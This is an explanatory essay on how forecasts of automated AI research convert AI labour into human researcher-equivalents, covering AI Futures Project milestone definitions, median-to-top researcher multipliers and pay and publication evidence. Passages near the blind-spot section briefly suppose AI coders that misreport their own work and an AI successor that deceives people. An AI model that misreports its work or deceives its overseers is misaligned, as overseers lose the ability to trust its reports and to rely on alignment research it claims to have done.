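# Converting AI labour into human researcher equivalents in forecasts of automated AI research

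## What forecasts convert, and why the choice of human matters

Automated AI research means using AI systems to improve AI systems: devising new methods, coding them, running experiments and interpreting the results. Forecasters estimate when AI will take over this work and how much faster AI will improve once it does. They mostly state AI ability in human units, saying for example that a system is "as good as the company's best coder" or that a thousand copies of it are worth a certain number of researchers. They then convert this comparison into a research speed, such as doing in three months what would take a human staff a year.

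The same conversion matters for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. An automated AI researcher could do that work too, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists this among the reasons for building one. A planner therefore needs the conversion to estimate both how quickly AI will grow more capable and whether alignment research can keep up.

### How AI research proceeds

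*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion to the AI 2027 scenario, describes a typical month at a leading AI company. Most of the computing power ("compute") goes to one big training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, and between these its members do miniature runs to test and debug their code. Ideas that work in miniature get a small-scale test, those that pass get a larger one, and the best go into the big run. The chips are rarely idle, because one team's experiments run while another team writes code or studies its results. This makes compute scarce, since running one experiment means delaying another.

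Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a finer breakdown, with over sixty tasks in six categories. It follows the approach of O*NET, the database economists use to split American jobs into tasks. OpenAI uses the same list to classify its own coding agents' work under the headings decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate.

Forecasting models usually include only two skills. Kokotajlo and Lifland separate experiment implementation (coding up, running and monitoring experiments) from experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them and interpreting the results). These are now usually called coding and research taste. Research taste here means skill at choosing research directions, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

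The two skills speed up research in different ways. Suppose AI makes coding a hundred times faster, which is roughly what Kokotajlo and Lifland assume for an AI that matches the best human coder and runs fast and in many copies. Research would speed up by much less, because the team still has to wait for experiments to finish, argue about the results and decide what to try next. A ten-week project with five weeks of coding and five weeks of other work would still take about five weeks.

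Researchers with better experimental taste get more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of this skill in AI systems, measures it by the chip time needed to reach a certain score. If an expert needs 40 hours and another researcher needs 20, the second has twice the expert's experimental taste. Better taste then works like extra compute, which the company is short of. However, reaching a score in half the time on the same chip is not the same as needing half as many chips, and because the test supplies the problem, it doesn't measure skill at picking problems worth solving.

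AI may also be better at one of the two than the other. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought coding was easier to automate, because training data for it is plentiful and a computer can often check whether code works. Checking whether an experiment was worth running is much harder.

### Why the units are human

The research institute Epoch AI points out that forecasters have mostly lacked a direct measure of how close AI is to doing AI research, so they have extrapolated trends in proxies instead. An important proxy is effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better software. This puts hardware and software gains on one scale. If better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third, and a company also doubles its training compute, its effective compute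 grows sixfold.

Effective compute is a rough scale. The efficiency gain from a new method can depend on the size of the training run, and the same Epoch AI article's best guess for software progress alone is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. A more basic problem is that the scale doesn't specify how much effective compute is enough to match a human researcher, so someone has to make that judgment.

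People have some idea of how fast a staff of human researchers makes progress, so measuring AI labour against such a staff gives a forecast a starting speed. Companies' safety thresholds and questions put to forecasters also use human units, but the following three examples each use a different human comparison. One of the triggers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is AI that could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. OpenAI's equivalent includes "a superhuman research-scientist agent", a phrase quoted in *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, which argues that nobody can measure such indicators. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI systems, asked forecasters how likely it is that, if AI reaches parity with top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027,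 the rate of AI progress then more than triples.

The main forecasting models all rest on some such comparison:

- In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland set up a ladder of milestones in human terms, estimate how long human researchers alone would need for each rung, and shorten that time by the speedup from AI.
- AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the successor to that forecast, tracks coding and research taste separately and combines them with compute to get the speed of research.
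- Tom Davidson's older Full Takeoff Model splits AI research into many tasks and automates a growing share of them as effective compute rises, a method that Epoch AI's GATE model shares.
- Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, starts from full automation and estimates whether software progress then accelerates or slows.
- METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is a cut-down version of the AI Futures Model.

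These modellers disagree about which unit to use. Davidson and Houlden convert improvements in AI into a larger number of parallel workers. The AI Futures Project considers this a much less natural unit than the quality of research taste. The group also admits that only some of its parameter values are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses.

### One AI equals how many researchers?

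A claim such as "one AI equals N researchers" expresses AI labour in researcher-equivalents. The value of N depends on three choices that forecasters do not always state.

The reference human is the person or group an AI is compared with, such as a company's median researcher, its best researcher or its whole staff. An AI worth five of one reference human may be worth less than one of another. TasteVal uses the best of the attempts at each task by at least two hired experts, which is a demanding standard but not the same as the best researcher at a leading company. In a survey by METR (2026), the reference human is the respondent. One question was how many copies of the respondent, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

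The estimated number of AI copies depends on the method. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* compares its own estimate with the older approach of dividing a company's compute by the computing power of a human brain. The older approach gives about 100,000 workers, some 500 times fewer than Epoch's estimate.

The conversion depends on which skill is compared. An AI can match a company's best programmer and still choose experiments worse than a new hire would, and a single number of researcher equivalents hides that gap. Adding people also helps more with some skills than others. Ten average programmers can write more code than one excellent programmer, but ten researchers with average judgement may never agree on the experiment that an excellent researcher would have picked.

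N can refer to hours, work done or the speed of progress. OpenAI counts hours of agent running time when it reports that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026. It warns that overall progress will probably not keep pace with such figures.

Work done is hard to count because people change what they do once AI speeds up some of it. METR (2026) gives an example. An engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (packages of changes to code), at an hour each. AI halves the time for a pull request and does nothing for documents. The old day's work now takes six hours, a gain of 33%. But the engineer still spends four hours on each activity, and so produces eight pull requests. This new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a gain of 50%. Under simple assumptions, the increase in the value of the work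 lies between the two figures. METR also considers a fivefold speedup on pull requests that each take five hours without AI, and the two gains are then 67% and 200%. An engineer who reports the hours that AI saved on today's tasks is reporting something close to the higher figure.

*Takeoff Forecast* measures the speed of progress with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without. Doubling how much researchers get done does not necessarily double the speed of progress, because research also needs compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly says that research output tends to rise by less than the uplift on human tasks.

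This confusion has already arisen over a safety policy. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, included a threshold for compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers noted that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) specified the rate of progress. In the current version's worked example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

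### Medians, percentiles and standard deviations

Forecasters describe the reference human with a few statistical terms, which a team of five researchers can illustrate. Suppose each researcher runs the same number of experiments, and the resulting improvements are worth 7, 14, 20, 28 and 56 points.

The median is the middle value, 20. The average is 25 because the one very productive person raises it. A percentile is a position in the ranking, so someone at the 84th percentile of a large group does better than 84% of its members.

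The standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their average, is about 17 points here. It describes this team badly, because a researcher two standard deviations below the average would produce less than nothing. Ratios describe the team better. The top researcher gets 2.8 times the median, and the bottom one gets roughly the median divided by 2.8. When the ratios balance like this, statisticians often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. Each standard deviation then multiplies or divides the median by a fixed factor. That factor is 2 for this team, so one standard deviation above the median is 40 points, two above is 80, and two below is 5. The top researcher, at 56, is about one and a half standard deviations above the median.

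On a bell curve, one standard deviation above the median is the 84th percentile and two is about the 98th. AI Futures Project uses this link between standard deviations and percentiles to place AI systems on a human scale, including systems better than any human on the staff.

The output of "the best researcher" also depends on the size of the group. The best of these five produces 2.8 times the median. If a thousand people had the same spread of ability, about one in 740 would be three or more standard deviations above the median and produce at least eight times the median output, and the best of the thousand would probably be at that level.

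### The same thousand copies, described twice

A planner at a hypothetical AI company has to decide how far to rely on copies of a new system for alignment research. The company can run a thousand copies, and its alignment team has enough chips for a hundred experiments a month.

In one briefing, the planner hears that each copy is as good as a median engineer. A thousand such copies would provide enough coding labour that code would stop holding the team up. But the team still has only enough chips for a hundred experiments a month, and the same people still choose which ones to run. The planner can reasonably conclude that alignment research will go somewhat faster until it is limited by compute and human judgement. The planner therefore asks for more chips, frees the senior researchers from other duties and makes no promises about solving hard problems.

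In another briefing, each copy is as good as a top researcher. If that includes taste in choosing experiments, a hundred experiments will yield more without any extra chips. For the invented team above, the yield rises by a factor of 2.8 if the median researcher used to choose the experiments, and by 2.2 if the whole team did. The planner might then let the AI set the research agenda, move people elsewhere, and accept a faster schedule for more capable systems, believing that alignment work will keep up.

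Both briefings describe identical copies, and both could be honest. One evaluator may have tested everyday engineering against ordinary staff, while another tested experiment design against experts, on short problems with a clear score. The planner could also make the mistake of multiplying, and record a thousand top researchers as 2,800 median ones. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why such headcounts mislead. Everyone can use an idea once it exists, so two research teams that do the same work produce hardly more than one. A thousand copies of one mind, however good its taste, may well propose the same experiment.

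If the planner wrongly believes the modest description, people will spend months on work the AI could have done better. Wrongly believing the flattering description is more dangerous, because the company will have built more capable systems while counting on alignment research that was never done.

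## The human benchmark inside each capability milestone

A forecaster can avoid the confusion in those two briefings by saying in advance which humans an AI has to match, at what skill level, how fast, in how many copies and on how much compute. The AI Futures Project does this with named milestones. An automated coder (AC) or superhuman coder (SC) takes over coding. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) or superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) takes over AI research as a whole. Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) extend the comparison to nearly all cognitive work.

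Kokotajlo and Lifland published definitions of the milestones in April 2025. The AI Futures Project rewrote most of these definitions for its new model that December, but changed the milestones' names less.

| Milestone | Reference human | Skill | Speed and copies | Compute allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC, April 2025 | The company's best coder | Coding for AI research, but not choosing experiments | 30 times the speed; 30 copies per human researcher | 5% of the company's |
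| AC, December 2025 | The project's whole coding staff, working without AI | Coding | Enough to keep the project at the same speed | 5% of the project's |
| SAR, April 2025 | The company's best researcher | All of AI research | 30 times the speed; 30 copies per human researcher | 5% |
| SAR, December 2025 | The project's researchers, if each were as good as the best | Research taste, plus all that an AC does | Enough to match those researchers | 1% for research taste, 5% for coding |
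| SIAR, April 2025 | The company's best researcher, whom the AI leads by twice the best's lead over the median | All of AI research | 30 times the speed; 30 copies per human researcher | No separate figure |
| SIAR, December 2025 | The same, with leads in standard deviations | As for SAR | As for SAR | As for SAR |
| TED-AI, December 2025 | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks, tested on 95% of US remote jobs | Enough to do any tenth of those jobs at once | Half of US AI compute for that tenth |
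| ASI, April 2025 | The best professional, whom the AI leads by twice the best's lead over the field's median | Every cognitive task | Roughly as for SAR | No separate figure |
| ASI, December 2025 | The same, but the median is that of all SAT-takers, if trained for the job | Virtually all cognitive tasks, tested on 95% of US remote jobs | No figure | The resources of a large tech company |

### From the best coder to the existing staff

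To reach SC, a company with 200 researchers would have to run 6,000 copies on 5% of its compute, with each copy finishing coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time the best coder takes. On paper, that is the labour of 180,000 copies of the best coder. The speed refers to finished tasks, so an AI that writes a thousand times faster than the best coder but needs thirty attempts at each task would only just meet the speed requirement. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*, a critique of the forecast, quotes a version of the definition that counts 30 copies per research engineer instead of per researcher. If 80 of the 200 researchers are engineers, that version requires only 2,400 copies.

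An AC only has to replace the coders that the project already has. If they are all removed and the AI gets 5% of the compute, the project must go as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI. The definition places the AC in the present day, so the bar doesn't rise as companies hire more people and take on harder work. Compute is limited because an AI that matched the coders but used half the chips would leave too few for experiments, which would slow the project down.

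Later updates explain AC by what a company would choose. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), AC is the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog called this wording ambiguous. Another asked how anyone would know when that point had come, and wondered whether AI might speed up development tenfold or a hundredfold while one unsolved problem still kept the engineers in their jobs.

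The forecasters expect a large speedup before AC. The definition compares AI alone with humans alone, but a real company has both, and together they can be much faster than either. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate in an AI Futures Project update was that AI would be making coding about 20 times faster by the time AC arrived. The full model's median was 32 times. If AI alone only just matches humans alone, a company that fired its engineers at the AC milestone would lose most of that speedup.

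The blog Planned Obsolescence uses a different comparison. It counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. Suppose humans alone progress at a speed of 1, AI alone at 2, and the two together at 10. The AI is faster than the humans, so it passes a test like the AI Futures Project's. But firing the staff would slow the company's progress by 80%, far more than the blog's test allows.

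### What happened to SAR

SAR changed in much the same way as the coding milestone. The April 2025 version does the job of the best researcher 30 times faster, and runs 30 times as many copies as there are researchers. The December 2025 version only has to match what the project's researchers could do if each were as good as the best of them. For the company with 200 researchers, the benchmark falls from the equivalent of 180,000 copies of its best researcher (200 × 30 × 30) to 200.

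The December definition also sets separate compute budgets for coding and research taste. The AI must qualify as an AC using 5% of the compute, and it gets 1% for research taste. Coding gets more because AI companies now spend more human labour on it than on thinking up and selecting experiments.

Both versions place a SIAR twice as far above the company's best researcher as the best is above the median. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland measured these gaps by the value of a researcher's labour, on a logarithmic scale, whereas the December version uses standard deviations. In the invented team of five, the best researcher was worth 2.8 times the median, so on the April measure a SIAR would be worth about eight times the best (2.8 × 2.8). However, Kokotajlo and Lifland also describe the SIAR as two doublings further above the best researcher than the best is above the median, which would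 make it worth about eleven times the best (2.8 × 4). The two descriptions agree only if the best researcher is worth exactly four times the median.

The latest description of SAR refers to a different group of researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best researchers without AI. Taken literally, this makes the milestone harder to reach, because the best researchers in the world are at least as good as the best at one company.

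This is probably only a change of wording. The sentence includes the word "roughly" and keeps the December comparison between AI alone and an all-star human team without AI. The same update takes one of its SAR dates from the existing AI Futures Model. Lifland and colleagues left the model's parameters as they were and kept only the simulated futures that fit METR's recent estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress. If they had meant to change the bar, they would have had to change it in the model too. If the leading company already employs many of the world's best researchers, the two bars are also close.

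### Experts, professionals and SAT-takers

A TED-AI matches or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. This is the milestone the AI Futures Project uses for "AGI" when it plots its forecasts. To qualify, an AI must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the US, given the resources of a large tech company and three months to prepare. It must be able to do any tenth of those jobs on half of the country's AI compute, but it needn't do them all at once.

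The short description and the test may compare AI to different humans. Ordinary accountants do most remote accounting jobs, and the test doesn't require an AI taking over such a job to match the best accountant in the country. TED-AI still covers a wide range of skills. When a reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* doubted that AI would soon equal expert mechanical engineers or architects, the reply was that TED-AI does include visual and spatial tasks.

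To count as ASI, an AI's lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional. In April 2025, the median professional meant the median of the whole field. The December version instead uses the hypothetical median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test, if they were all trained professionally for the job. The AI Futures Project made this change because the requirement would otherwise depend on how large and how competent each profession happens to be.

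Using the median SAT-taker after professional training as the benchmark, instead of the median working professional, makes ASI harder to reach in selective professions. The median working mathematician is probably much better than the median SAT-taker would be after the same training, so using the lower median widens the gap that ASI has to double. The change makes little difference for a job that most people can learn to do well.

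The choice of comparison group can matter more than the range of skills. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an AI 2027 author split the April 2025 step from SIAR to ASI into two parts and compared each with the step from SAR to SIAR, counting doublings of cumulative research effort. Extending the AI's lead in AI research from one company to the whole field would take about 0.75 times as many doublings as the step from SAR to SIAR. Extending the lead from AI research to every cognitive task would take 0.5 times as many. These numbers are guesses, and they assume that skill at AI research carries over to other work.

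### Three awkward systems

Suppose a company can run a million copies of an AI equivalent to a median engineer on 5% of its compute. This AI is not an SC, because each copy would have to be 30 times as fast as the best coder, however many copies there are. It could well be an AC, since only total output counts there. But that output must include everything the project needs. If only two people on the project can repair the training software when it fails in a new way, and none of the copies can, the AI is not an AC.

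The million engineers are not a SAR either, because copying a median engineer doesn't improve that engineer's taste. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalled that the new model gives only about a 15-fold speedup, even with unlimited coding labour.

An AI with the taste of the best researchers and mediocre coding skills would be very useful, because human engineers could code the experiments it picked. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* quotes a more extreme case from the AI 2027 team. In that case, coding and running experiments takes up half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all, but the AI chooses experiments so well that progress more than doubles. None of the milestones would mark the arrival of such an AI, because AC and SC are about coding, and SAR requires coding as well as taste. Under the December definition, an AI with excellent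 taste could still become a SAR if its mediocre coding were cheap enough for many copies to replace the coding staff, but the April definition rules this out.

An AI could be better than any individual researcher even if all its copies overlook the same mistake, such as test questions that have leaked into the training data. In a human team, someone with a different background might notice. The April definitions partly address this by requiring enough diversity of expertise to outdo other top people with complementary skills. However, the AI only has to do so on average, and a single blind spot may hardly affect the average. The December definition compares an AC with the whole coding staff, so a blind spot in coding counts if it slows the project. For research taste, the December model uses a single measure of how much value the AI gets from each experiment. A shared error could lower that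 value, but in the model this would look the same as a general lack of skill.

A blind spot that doesn't slow progress wouldn't keep an AI from reaching a milestone. Lifland explained, in a comment quoted in *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, that the milestones are meant to cover what researchers and engineers do to improve AI's ability to do AI research. An AI might do all of that very well but miss signs that its successor is deceiving people. It would still be a SAR, though handing alignment research over to it would be a mistake. In some cases such weaknesses might delay a milestone, because nobody can rely on AI coders that misjudge or misreport their own work. In the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead called it plausible that "epistemics and alignment" will be what holds up AC.

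### Does the weakest skill set the milestone?

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies this rule to the speedups in the April 2025 forecast, which reach 2,000 times at ASI. People doing AI research design, code and interpret experiments, but they also collect and clean data, design evaluations, look after training runs and test for safety. Some of these activities will be harder to automate than others.

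The critic gave a numerical example in the comments. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI becomes vastly better than humans at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but is no real help with the other ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can speed up by a factor of at most 100, however good the AI is at everything else.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that the milestones already rule this out. An AI counts as an SC only if it beats research engineers at all pure research engineering, including any part that would otherwise be a bottleneck. A SAR has to be good enough at every necessary part of research, which Greenblatt expected to mean being competitive with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. On this reading, an AI that can't help with ten necessary activities has not reached the milestone, so its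 limited speedup is not evidence against the forecast.

One AI 2027 author thought this slightly too strict, because a SAR could be worse than humans at some activities. It couldn't be worse at many of them, or much worse at any, and still do the best researcher's job 30 times faster. Greenblatt agreed, provided that those weaknesses didn't slow the work and that adding human researchers would hardly help.

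Greenblatt also argued that even if the AI were only as good as humans at the ten difficult activities, it would do them 30 times faster, which raises the limit from 100 to 3,000. This was a good answer in April 2025, when the definition included 30 times human speed. The December SAR has no speed requirement of its own, so anyone who makes this argument today has to show separately that AI would do those activities much faster than people.

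In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the critic admitted having misread "AI researcher" in the milestones as someone with that job title, when the forecasters meant nearly everyone who helps make better models. The critic therefore withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law limits progress after a milestone, but thought such broad milestones might take longer to reach. The critic also asked for a full list of the activities that go into a new model. Lifland doubted the list would matter so much, because he expected AI's skills to develop more evenly and research taste to carry over between areas.

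Greenblatt is right about what the April definitions mean, but a forecaster who defines SAR as an AI with no serious weakness must then include the time needed to overcome any weaknesses in the forecast. The benchmarks behind the forecasts are poor at finding those weaknesses. They mostly consist of tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and the critic points out that an AI can succeed at 50% or even 80% of such tasks while making slow progress on an important class of problems. AI could therefore be brilliant at most of AI research but bad at a few necessary parts of it for a long time. Knowing the date of SAR wouldn't be enough for a planner to decide what to do in that period.

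### What happens when readers mix up the dates

In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman coder (SC) was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, their medians for an automated coder (AC) a year later were mid-2028 and mid-2030. AC is easier to reach than SC, so the same date for AC implies a later one for SC, and treating the two milestones as the same would hide that delay. The delay may be small, since Lifland describes SC as "similar but somewhat stronger". In December 2025 the AI Futures Project compared the same milestone across models by also calculating an SC date with its new model, and found a delay of roughly three to five years compared with one version of the old model.

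SAR is easier to misread because its name stayed the same while its definition changed. The AI 2027 scenario put SAR in August 2027, and Lifland and colleagues again expect it in 2027. But the scenario's SAR was 30 times as fast as the best researcher and ran in 30 times as many copies as there were researchers, so the earlier prediction was much bolder than the current one. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have also assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any delay from government intervention or a deliberate slowdown.

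Adding intervals from different forecasts causes further errors. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated a median of 0.3 years from SC to SAR. Adding this to a forecast for AC leaves out the time from AC to SC, and gives a date for the old SAR milestone, not the current one. METR's simpler model doesn't separate coding from research taste, and METR reads its predictions as being about the time to AC or SAR, so they can't be used to measure the gap between the two.

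Planned Obsolescence warns that changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast for people who expect powerful AI within a few years. An alignment team that mistakes the AC date for the SAR date will expect AI to choose good experiments when it can only be relied on to code them. A team that makes the opposite mistake will not have planned enough experiments to use cheap coding labour when it arrives.

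## How much better the best researchers are than the median

The SAR and SIAR milestones compare an AI with a company's best researcher, and SIAR also depends on how far ahead of the median that researcher is. A forecast that uses these milestones needs a number for this gap, called the median-to-top multiplier. AI 2027's forecasters have used six different values, which don't all measure the same thing.

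| Value | Comparison | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A company where everyone matches its best, against one where everyone matches its median | The forecasters' guess before their survey |
| 6.25 | The same | Median answer of eight people |
| 3.25 | The same, for research taste only | The same survey |
| 2.5 | A company where everyone matches its best, against the real company | Square root of 6.25 |
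| 3.7 | Value per experiment, top researcher against median | December 2025 model |
| 4 | The same | Kokotajlo and Lifland, August 2026 |
| 4.35 | The same | Halstead, August 2026 |

### Eight friends at two companies

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight friends who were or had been researchers or engineers at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was a factor of 6.25. Before seeing the answers, they had guessed a factor of four.

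That is their paraphrase of the question. Elsewhere they describe it as comparing two companies with the same compute, one with only copies of its best researcher and the other with only copies of its median researcher. Copies of one person have the same blind spots, while equally good colleagues may not, so the two wordings might well get different answers.

The median of eight answers is the midpoint between the fourth and fifth, so asking one or two different friends could have changed it a lot. Friends may also share the forecasters' views on how much talent matters. But unlike most people who guess at this number, these eight had worked with the kind of people they were judging.

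For research taste alone, the median survey answer was 3.25 times. Dividing the overall figure of 6.25 by 3.25 leaves a factor of about 1.9 for coding and other skills. This split is rough, because the median answers to the two questions may have come from different people.

The forecaster's choice of figure matters a lot. Kokotajlo and Lifland used 3.25 for AI beyond SAR because they expected that engineering would no longer limit research. A SIAR is two such gaps above a SAR, so they squared 3.25 and got a roughly tenfold gain in the speed of progress. Squaring 6.25 would have given a 39-fold gain.

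The lowest value, 2.5, is for a company that starts with its real staff and brings everyone up to the level of the best. A real staff already includes the best researchers, so the gain is smaller than the 6.25 for an all-median staff. The forecasters assumed it was half as large on a logarithmic scale, which means taking the square root, and gave a 90% interval of 1.25 to 5. A modeller should therefore use 2.5 when replacing a real staff with top-level AI, but 6.25 when improving an AI workforce from median to top level.

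Assuming half gives the best researchers a lot of weight. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers whose output is lognormally distributed, and the best produces 6.25 times as much as the median. The average researcher produces only about 1.2 times as much as the median. If output simply added up, a company where everyone matched the best researcher would therefore be about five times as fast as this one. The lower figure of 2.5 makes sense if the best researchers already set the direction for everyone else.

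### From 3.25 to 4.35

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post that introduced the December 2025 model, defines the multiplier as a top researcher's value per selected experiment divided by a median researcher's. A reader's summary in the comments puts the multiplier at 3.7 and the top researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median.

The forecasters' estimate of how much better the best researchers' taste is than the median researcher's rose slightly, from 3.25 to 3.7. The earlier figure of 6.25 isn't directly comparable with 3.7 because it covered more than taste.

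Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead gave separate estimates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026). Lifland raised his median estimate from 3.7 to 4, Halstead chose 4.35, and Kokotajlo stayed at 4. The AI Futures Project attributes Lifland's change, and part of Halstead's choice, to TasteVal, a taste evaluation that was unpublished at the time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for it across eight tasks. TasteVal compares AI systems with experts, so it is only indirect evidence of how much better a company's best researcher is than its median researcher.

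These revisions are small compared with the uncertainty. The change from 3.7 to 4.35 is an 18% increase, whereas the answer in the survey of eight nearly doubled when the question covered all skills instead of taste alone.

The model assumes that taste is lognormally distributed, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies it by the same factor. If 3.1 standard deviations multiply taste by 3.7, each one multiplies it by about 1.5. A researcher at the 90th percentile then gets 1.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, and the top researcher gets about 2.2 times as much as the one at the 90th percentile.

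The modellers surveyed 12 people to check the assumption that every standard deviation counts equally. They compared the gap per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top with the gap per standard deviation between the median and the top. The ratio is 1 if the assumption holds. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, one of the modellers reported a median ratio of 1.01 for a population of 1,000 researchers and 0.95 for one of 100, and advised taking the result with "a huge grain of salt".

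The advice is sound, both because the sample is small and because the two ranges overlap. The stretch from the 90th percentile to the top makes up 1.8 of the 3.1 standard deviations between the median and the top. If each standard deviation above the 90th percentile counted for twice as much, on a logarithmic scale, as each one below it, the ratio would still be only about 1.26, and twelve people's guesses could easily be off by that much. The survey is compatible with a constant gap, but it can't rule out a much steeper climb near the top. It provides no evidence about AI systems that are better than any human.

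### What pay can show

Kokotajlo and Lifland also point to pay. AI companies offer their top researchers very large pay packages, which suggests they consider them worth far more than their colleagues. Pay varies much less below the median than above it. The forecasters think this partly reflects a real difference in how much researchers' abilities vary, because companies try not to hire anyone below a certain standard.

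Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough figures based on pay surveys, a salary website and news reports. Postdocs earn around $50,000 a year, most researchers at leading AI companies around $1 million, and superstars more than $30 million. If pay were proportional to skill, the gap between superstars and their colleagues would be larger than any of the survey figures.

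Small differences in skill can lead to large differences in pay, which the economist Sherwin Rosen called the superstar effect. It occurs when one person's work can reach a huge market and several slightly worse people can't replace that person. Suppose a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar would get insights from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they would all find the same two insights. But the third insight might improve a product that almost a billion people use, so the company would pay far more than 1.5 times as much for someone who is 1.5 times as good.

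Figures for other occupations fit this explanation. According to Epoch AI, an actor at the 90th percentile of earnings makes 4.2 times as much as the median actor, but for truck drivers the ratio is only 1.4. An actor can reach any number of people with one film, while a truck driver can drive only one truck at a time, though actors may well also differ more in ability.

Rivalry pushes pay up further. If a company believes that whoever wins the race to automate human work will earn trillions of dollars, even a small improvement in its chances is worth a great deal of money. Meta reportedly offered packages of $100 million to recruit researchers from OpenAI. Some of that money may buy secrets, because top researchers know the results of expensive experiments that competitors haven't run. A company that already has those results wouldn't gain such secrets from an AI with the same skill. Many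 top researchers also manage teams, so their pay covers more than their own research.

Pay also depends on bargaining, since a researcher with an offer from a competitor can ask for more than an equally good colleague without one. For these reasons, pay is a poor guide to whether the multiplier is nearer two or ten. But companies' willingness to pay so much for one person does suggest that they can't get the same results by hiring several cheaper ones.

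### Papers and programs

Pay can also understate differences in output. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), William Shockley counted the publications of scientists at American laboratories and found that some published at least 50 times as fast as others. Yet a scientist had to produce 30% to 50% more to earn 10% more. If that relation held at every salary level, someone earning twice a colleague's salary would publish about 7 to 19 times as much. Laboratories in the 1950s evidently didn't bid for talent as AI companies do now.

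Shockley found that scientists' publication rates roughly followed a lognormal distribution, and suggested that this was because writing a paper takes several abilities whose effects multiply. He listed eight, from thinking of a good problem to persisting with revisions for a journal. On this model, a scientist who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight would publish about 25 times as many papers. Epoch AI likewise notes that if skills multiply, pay among AI researchers would follow a lognormal distribution.

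At least three of the abilities Shockley lists resemble research taste: thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and knowing when to stop. Being 50% better at each of the three gives a 3.4-fold advantage. This is close to the survey's 3.25, but only by coincidence, since the 50% was just an illustration. The calculation does show that one researcher can have much better taste than another without being a genius at any one part of it.

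Shockley's 50-fold range runs from the least to the most productive scientists. If the distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the most productive would publish about seven times as much as the median, which is close to the survey's 6.25 for all skills. But he counted papers, and a paper can have almost no value. A head of department who signs everyone's papers will look extremely productive, as will anyone with a large staff and good equipment.

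Citations are closer to a measure of value, but they depend more on luck. In *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), Sinatra and colleagues studied the careers of 2,887 physicists and found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other. They explained a paper's impact as luck multiplied by a personal factor that stays about the same throughout a career. If they are right, comparing researchers by their greatest successes exaggerates differences in skill. People asked about their "best" colleague probably think of those successes. The personal factor is a better guide to skill, though it could include the benefits of a famous name or a well-funded laboratory.

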